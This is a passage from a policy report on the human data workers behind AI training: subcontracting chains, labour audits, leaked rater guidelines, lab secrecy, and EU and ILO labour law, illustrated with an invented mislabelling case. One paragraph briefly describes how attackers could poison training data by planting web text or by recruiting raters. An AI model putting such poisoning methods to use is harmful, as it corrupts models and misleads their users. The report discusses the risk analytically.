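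Some comparisons can narrow down the possible causes of a model's behavior. If a developer releases both the base model and the finished one, a tester can see whether a habit was there before any rater got involved, as the study of sycophancy in open models did. With closed models, testers usually have only the finished product. They may also be testing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation and can quickly rewrite, so a change in tone may have nothing to do with raters' labels.

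A good test result can also be misleading, because a model trained on similar questions could pass an honesty test and still flatter a restaurant owner. None of the 13 companies in the index discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Testers can reduce the risk by writing new questions and keeping them private.

### Workers' requests for their own files

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation has a month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used this right on behalf of moderators in Kenya and Nigeria. Five of the seven researchers belong to the African Content Moderators Union.

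African workers can use a European law because it also covers organisations that send personal data into or out of the EU, wherever the person lives. In four cases, the researchers obtained documents from outsourcing firms, including employment contracts and confidentiality agreements the workers had never received copies of. The contracts did not describe what the moderators' work would involve.

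These documents are better evidence than a worker's memory of them, and the firms had a legal duty to hand them over. Fairwork's review of Sama, by contrast, depended on the company's cooperation. Sama made 24 policy changes as a result and scored five out of ten in 2023, but its score fell to three in the next review.

Four cases can't show what is typical, and a contract reveals little about a model's values. A broader request might produce task times, quality scores and reviewers' corrections, which would help show whether a rater had time to read the guideline. Companies might refuse to release some of these records because they disagree about what counts as personal data. The guideline probably isn't personal data, and neither is the lab's decision about how to use a batch of labels. The cousin in Antananarivo would have trouble requesting anything, since every record of his work is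 in someone else's name.

A regulator that took up a complaint about data work could demand internal records that no individual worker can get. Euronews' *Why should big tech know what you're working on?* (October 2026) reported that noyb, a European digital rights group, was filing complaints against Scale AI over how its platform Outlier tracks 900,000 workers. These are allegations, and they concern surveillance, not the quality or values of the data.

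Success might also make auditing harder, because the logs that intrude on workers' privacy are among the records an auditor would use to check their pay and time limits. If Scale responded by keeping fewer logs, workers would have more privacy but could lose some of this evidence.

### Leaked guidelines

A leaked guideline can show what raters were told to prefer, which neither a behavioural test nor an employment contract can. If a model praises users before correcting them and a leaked page instructs raters to choose such answers, the raters' personal taste is no longer the obvious explanation. The accounts of Google telling its raters to stop skipping specialised answers are similarly useful because they identify the client as the source of the change.

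But a document shows only what someone wrote, and perhaps when. Raters may have received a shorter version or ignored it, and the lab may have thrown the labels away. Anyone with the link could read certain Scale AI guidelines and could edit some of them, so a copy from that source might not match what the client approved. People also leak what they find shocking, so leaked documents are a poor guide to ordinary instructions.

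Leaks can also hurt workers. The hackers who broke into Mercor reportedly took contractors' identity documents along with company data. A worker who passes a guideline to a journalist may be breaking a confidentiality agreement and risking their job.

The evidence is stronger in combination. In the tenant case, tests could show that the fault is worse in French, the contractor's file could confirm the project and the time limit, and a leaked translation could contain the altered rule. Together they would make the translation the most likely cause. But the lab may never have trained on those labels, and only its records could show whether it did.

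### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Anthropic told the index's researchers that it uses its own teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that further details are proprietary, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google mainly cites security, arguing that detailed reporting gives attackers a roadmap to "reconstruct, infer or manipulate the training data". OpenAI disclosed nothing on the three indicators and gave no reason, and Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records the same for Meta.

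Anthropic's argument is a good one for current guidelines, which reveal what a lab is trying to fix and how. It is also reasonable for what a lab pays scarce experts, because a competitor could offer them more. It is much less convincing for the countries where raters live or the protections they have. Labs also disagree about what needs to be kept secret. Google named the model families that generate its synthetic data and explained what the data is for, while Anthropic withheld the same information as proprietary.

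Google's worry about manipulation is realistic for web data, because someone who knows which sites a lab copies can poison the data by planting text on them. To poison preference labels, an attacker would have to become a rater or recruit some, and knowing the vendor's name would help. But the press has already named many vendors, and those vendors advertise for workers. Publishing a minimum wage would give an attacker nothing useful. Wan and colleagues also point out that Google and Anthropic disclose how they protect their models from theft, which is at least as sensitive.

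Companies may also have unstated reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data in general. A lab that published its detailed instructions to individual raters could also give evidence to anyone trying to prove that it jointly employs them. A careful lawyer would raise this risk, but nobody has shown that fear of it drives the secrecy.

### Would confidential access be enough?

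Most of these objections are to publication, so a lab could meet them by showing its records to an auditor who has to keep them secret. The auditor would need only a sample. If 1% of labels share a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty label. Faults such as a bad translation tend to come in batches, so the sample would have to be larger or cover many batches, but it could still be a tiny part of the data. Competitors would learn nothing from the audit, and an attacker would have to break into the auditor's systems to get the records. The auditor could reduce that risk by working on the lab's premises.

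Five of the 13 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already name outside parties that they contract to evaluate their models' risks. But judging by the index scores, at most two companies, IBM and possibly Writer, named an independent party with direct access to their training data. Google refused to give such access on the same security grounds that it gave for not publishing the data, although giving an auditor access is much less risky than publishing.

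A confidential audit may not be honest. If the lab picks the sample and pays the auditor, it recreates the conditions that made factory audits unreliable. The public would also have to trust a conclusion it can't check. The auditor would need the right to publish a verdict without revealing the guideline or the names of workers, so that the lab couldn't suppress a damning report.

The harder problem is that a lab can give an auditor access only to its own files. To learn what raters saw and earned, the auditor would also need access to the vendors and subcontractors, and permission to interview workers despite their confidentiality agreements. In the tenant case, the auditor could then reach the contractor, but would learn about the cousin only if she felt safe enough to mention him.

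## Which remedies would close the gaps?

An honest audit can uncover a hidden subcontractor, but it doesn't get the workers paid or their labels corrected. A hypothetical case helps to compare remedies that might.

A lab orders 50,000 labels from its main vendor at $2 each. Each label records whether a chatbot's answer to a medical question in Portuguese is safe. The vendor has enough staff for 30,000 labels. Without telling the lab, it passes the other 20,000 to a small company in Mozambique for $1 each, and that company promises 40 freelancers 60 cents a label. The company's translation of the guideline leaves out a line about children's doses, so a quarter of its labels are wrong, compared with 5% of the main vendor's. Then the company stops answering messages. It owes each freelancer $300, or $12,000 in all.

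The freelancers need someone to pay them, and the lab needs to find 5,000 bad labels. If the model starts giving careless answers about children's medicine, the public needs someone who can explain why.

### Codes and ratings

Sourcing codes are the companies' own rules for buying data work. Silva notes that Google has guidelines for ethical sourcing. Amazon told SOMO that its Supply Chain Standards "apply to all suppliers of goods and services" and require safe conditions and respectful treatment. Microsoft has studied the risks to data workers in its AI supply chain. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has published more specific advice. It recommends paying above the local living wage, running a pilot, checking the instructions before using them, and giving workers a regular way to ask questions.

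These codes mostly concern workers' treatment, though pilots and tested instructions also improve the data. A pilot might have revealed the missing line about children, but only if the Mozambican raters had taken part. A code applies to a second vendor only if the first one passes it on, and usually only the buyer enforces it. Silva found too little public information about vendors and oversight to judge whether the codes work. The comparison with the clothing industry is discouraging, since Nike's suppliers had all signed the same code and still treated their workers very differently.

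Fairwork, an outside assessor, awards companies up to ten points, two each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It had rated only four of the 30 vendors on SOMO's list, and all four scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise. Du and Okolo cite a wider Fairwork study that included a survey of more than 700 workers. None of the 15 platforms in that study did better than the "bare minimum".

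Scale AI told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation "remains overly subjective in key areas", and that safeguards keep its contributors' earnings at or above local minimum wages. The complaint is reasonable about fair management, which requires judgement, but weaker about pay, because Scale could settle that question by publishing hourly earnings that include unpaid waiting time. Fairwork awards a point only when it finds enough evidence, so a low score can result from insufficient evidence. Appen said it had since introduced rates equivalent to at least the local minimum wage. The rating, the workers' campaign over the Google contract, or both may have encouraged this change.

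Fairwork also offers AI companies a voluntary certificate. Its value depends on whether buyers care about it and whether good marks in one area can offset bad ones in another. GIZ points to the second problem in B Corp, a general certificate for responsible business. B Corp required 80 points out of 200 from any mix of areas, so a firm could make up for poor treatment of workers with good environmental practices. B Corp's owner announced minimum standards for each area from 2026. Neither scheme would have helped in the invented case, because nobody had rated the company in Mozambique.

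### Due diligence laws

A due diligence law requires a company to look for harm in its supply chain and address it. The most ambitious is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, but amendments narrowed it considerably in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. A foreign lab with €10 billion in worldwide sales would qualify if 15% of them were in the EU. Silva expects the directive to cover the big technology companies.

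It will not apply to any of them before July 2029. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives that as the date when companies must start to comply, and July 2028 as the deadline for national laws.

The directive concerns workers' treatment and the environment, so it doesn't cover mislabelled medicine questions unless they point to a problem with working conditions. It can apply to companies beyond the main vendor, but the amendments make that less likely. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) explains that companies need to assess only the most likely and severe harms, and that they give priority to their direct partners. They should ask a partner for information only where necessary, and only as a last resort if the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees. Many data vendors fall below that threshold if their freelancers don't count as employees. A lab could therefore comply without learning that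 the company in Mozambique existed.

National regulators will enforce the directive and can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a lab with €10 billion in sales, that is €300 million, which should be enough to make it take the rules seriously, but none of the fine would go to the freelancers. According to RegFollower, a regulatory news site, the amendments also removed the common EU rules on civil liability. The freelancers would have to rely on whichever country's law governed their claim. The amended directive also no longer requires a company to drop a harmful supplier as a last resort, which may be better for the workers, given what happened to Appen's workers when Google left.

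Germany's supply chain act is already in force. It applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, which includes Amazon but probably not a lab with a small Munich office. According to GIZ, the act allows fines of up to €8 million or 2% of turnover and requires a complaints channel that workers can use. It focuses on direct suppliers, and companies have to look further down the chain only when there are signs of a serious violation. A complaint from the freelancers in Mozambique could be such a sign, but they would need to know where to send it. The act may also change, because in September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish its annual reports and limit fines to serious breaches.

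Norway's Transparency Act may be more useful to a union with few resources. People can ask a covered company about labour conditions in its supply chain, and the company must answer within three weeks. The answer need not include pay per task.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws has improved data workers' conditions. In its regional consultations, the Aapti Institute found that labour organisers and local policymakers often knew little about the laws, which limits how much any law that depends on complaints can help.

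### Platform-work laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives more direct rights to people who get tasks through an app or website. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains that if the platform controls their work, the law presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them. Platforms must also tell the authorities how many people work through them, what those people earn on average and which intermediaries are involved, according to Lexgo's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them*. An inspector could use this information to find a hidden second vendor if the platform knew about it and reported it.

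Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed its own law. Late governments risk fines, such as the €34 million Germany had to pay in 2025 over a whistleblower directive.

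According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the directive's article on subcontracting requires countries to ensure that people hired through an intermediary have the same protection as those hired by the platform. The measures must include, "where appropriate", joint and several liability, which lets a worker claim the whole debt from either company. *Article 3 in the Platform Work* calls this "possibly the most ambiguous provision in the Directive" and expects its effects to differ widely between countries.

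If the 40 freelancers lived in Italy and the main vendor ran its projects through a platform, they might be able to collect the $12,000 from the main vendor. They can't in Mozambique, because the directive covers only work performed in the EU. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)762* shows that this limit was already in the Commission's proposal. The lab would have no duties under the directive in either case, because it is the platform's customer and the duties fall on the platform and its intermediaries. Microsoft, however, might count as the platform itself when someone in the EU works on UHRS through Clickworker, because it owns the system that delivers the tasks.

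A newer treaty could help workers outside Europe. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted it on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* by De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations.

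The treaty covers online work, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work as an example. Crowdwork platforms fit the treaty's definition well, but an outsourcing firm whose managers hand out tasks in an office may not, because the definition requires automated decision-making systems.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines an intermediary as any company that makes a worker available "as part of a subcontracting chain", with no limit on the number of tiers. Each country that ratifies it must decide how to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries. Platform workers, including the self-employed, must receive what their contracts promise, on time and in full. If Mozambique had ratified the treaty, its government would have had to make someone responsible for the missing $12,000.

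The treaty would not have required a raise in the 60-cent rate, because it guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and asks governments to consider extending it to the self-employed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* notes that the treaty leaves the debates about pay, social protection and employment status unsettled. The treaty also gives workers the right to leave a situation that seriously endangers their health. De Stefano thinks this right should protect online workers from harmful content, which would make it valuable for safety labelling, but courts have not yet ruled on that reading.

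The treaty takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it can't come into force before June 2027. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) points out that it binds only the countries that ratify it. Those countries' own courts and inspectors will have to enforce it. The treaty gives the lab no duties as a customer. It also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a vendor could cite that requirement to keep its clients' names secret.

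Neither European directive fully covers both the lab and the second vendor. The due diligence directive can apply to the lab but barely covers the second vendor. The platform directive covers the second vendor, but it doesn't apply to the lab and protects nobody in Mozambique.

### Reporting by language

The EU already requires some companies to report publicly on an outsourced workforce. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. They don't have to name their vendors or state what moderators earn.

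Under a similar rule for AI labs, outsiders would learn something about data quality and about whose judgement influences a model. The rule could also help expose hidden subcontracting. Suppose the main vendor has 60 Portuguese raters who can each produce about 500 labels before the deadline, or 30,000 in total, but the lab received 50,000. A regulator with both figures would know to ask who made the rest. The vendor could hide the gap by counting the Mozambicans as its own staff. A person who works in three languages might also appear three times. The rule would also need to include languages such as Swahili, which matter to the workers and users concerned but have no official status in the EU.

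GIZ proposes that labs also disclose who their vendors are, what workers are paid, and how much disturbing material workers see. Governments could require this when they buy AI systems, without waiting for a new law. The requirement would bind only companies that want government business, though most large labs probably do.

### What a lab can change itself

A lab could adopt the following measures without any legislation.

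| Measure | Mainly answers for | How far it reaches | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before subcontracting | Data quality | Tier two, if the main vendor is honest | The lab, through its contract |
| Public supplier list | Workers' treatment | Every tier the lab includes | Workers, unions and journalists who notice omissions |
| Binding agreement with unions | Workers' treatment | Every tier the agreement covers | Arbitrators and courts |
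| Pay floor with a guarantee | Workers' treatment | Every tier, if the lab pays when a vendor doesn't | Workers, by claiming from the lab |
| Direct hiring | All three | There are no tiers left | Labour courts and inspectors, for working conditions |
| Provenance records | Data quality and the model's values | Every company that keeps them honestly | The lab and its auditors |

In the invented case, a contract that forbids subcontracting would let the lab sue its main vendor, but it might not have prevented the problem, because the vendor had promised more labels than its staff could produce. Taking on more work than they could do is also the most likely reason clothing factories sent orders elsewhere. A lab would do better to allow one approved subcontractor and remove the pressure to hide others. Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, recommends predictable volumes, realistic deadlines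 and mapping suppliers down to the third tier. With two more weeks, the main vendor might have done the whole order itself.

A supplier list would name the main vendor but omit the company in Mozambique. The omission could still be useful if the freelancers could notice it. They don't know who the client is, but they know the project's code name. An independent body could hold the list and tell anyone who enters a code whether their employer has permission to work on that project, without revealing the lab's name.

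Data workers have no equivalent of the Bangladesh Accord, under which unions could take brands to arbitration. Several organisations could now negotiate one, including the African Content Moderators Union, Kenya's Data Labelers Association and a global alliance of moderators' unions. The agreement would have to cover everyone who works on a lab's data, because one limited to listed vendors would exclude the Mozambican workers. It should also require labs to give notice before leaving a vendor. The Accord's record on building repairs is somewhat encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a similar agreement would improve pay.

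A pay floor does little when the employer doesn't pay at all, so the lab needs to guarantee the wages. It could hold back 15% of the $100,000 order until a sample of workers confirms they have been paid. When the Mozambican company disappeared, the lab would pay the freelancers $12,000 out of the $15,000 it had kept. This private version of chain liability also gives the main vendor a strong reason to choose its subcontractors carefully. It would not fix the labels, and in the United States it could make the lab look more like a joint employer.

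Direct hiring is the most thorough remedy, and Germany is considering a version of it for delivery platforms. In September 2026 the Bundesrat asked the federal government for a bill to carry out the platform directive, and the government was examining a possible ban on subcontracting, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support such a ban for food delivery. Couriers have to work in the customer's city, so a delivery platform can't avoid the ban by hiring elsewhere. An AI lab could, and if it had to employ its Portuguese-language raters directly, it would probably look for them in Lisbon.

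### A record attached to every label

A provenance record would show which company produced a label, when, under which version of the guideline, and at what rate of pay. Suppose the lab rechecks a random 300 of the 50,000 labels and finds 39 errors where it expected 15. Without provenance records, it would know only that the overall error rate was 13%, and might discard the whole order. The records would show that about 120 of the rechecked labels came from Mozambique, with 30 errors (25%), and 180 from the main vendor, with nine (5%). The lab could then redo only the 20,000 labels from Mozambique.

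The record would also help the lab trace the model's behaviour to the version of the guideline with the missing line and identify which labels to leave out when retraining.

A vendor that hides a subcontractor will probably put its own name on the labels, so some of the record should come from the labelling software instead of a form that the vendor fills in. The software can calculate a fingerprint of the guideline on the rater's screen, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. A vendor would find it hard to explain why 20,000 labels had a different fingerprint. If each company also had to sign its part of the record, a false entry would be easier to prove in court. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such records in data work. The nearest evidence is from the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

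### What these remedies would cost

Better pay would noticeably raise the price of simple labels. Doubling the freelancers' rate to $1.20 and paying the same extra 60 cents on every label would increase the cost of the order from $100,000 to $130,000. The percentage increase would be smaller for expensive work. If a reinforcement learning task costs $200 and the lab spends $2,400 on computing to train with it, doubling the price of the task adds about 8% to the combined cost. A university or small company that buys only simple labels would have more reason to complain.

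The greater danger is that poor people lose work. Silva cites a count of almost 500 companies that collect and label data. If a lab has to vet, guarantee and monitor every supplier, it will be tempted to keep a few large ones and drop the rest, including small firms in places like Antananarivo. Labs could also replace more human labels with AI feedback. Sharing the cost of audits, as Runyon suggests, would help small vendors stay in the market. It would be bad for workers if a rule drove out Karya, a smaller platform that, according to Du and Okolo, promises fair wages to rural Indians.

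Provenance records also create risks for the people they describe. A file that describes a rater as a Portuguese-speaking nurse in one Mozambican town might identify a single person, and hackers could steal it, as they reportedly did with Mercor's files. A safer design would replace names with codes, let an independent body hold the key, and show the lab only groups of, say, 20 people or more. It would also need a rule against punishing people for what the records reveal. Otherwise workers who share an account with a cousin would have reason to hide it better.

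Finally, a buyer can move the work to a country with weaker rules, as Meta's moderation moved from Kenya to Ghana. This is a serious threat to laws that depend on where the worker lives. If Mozambique ratified the ILO treaty and Angola didn't, a vendor could move the Portuguese labeling work to Angola within days. The lab would still be subject to the EU's due diligence directive, which depends on its sales in Europe, unless it gave up its European customers.
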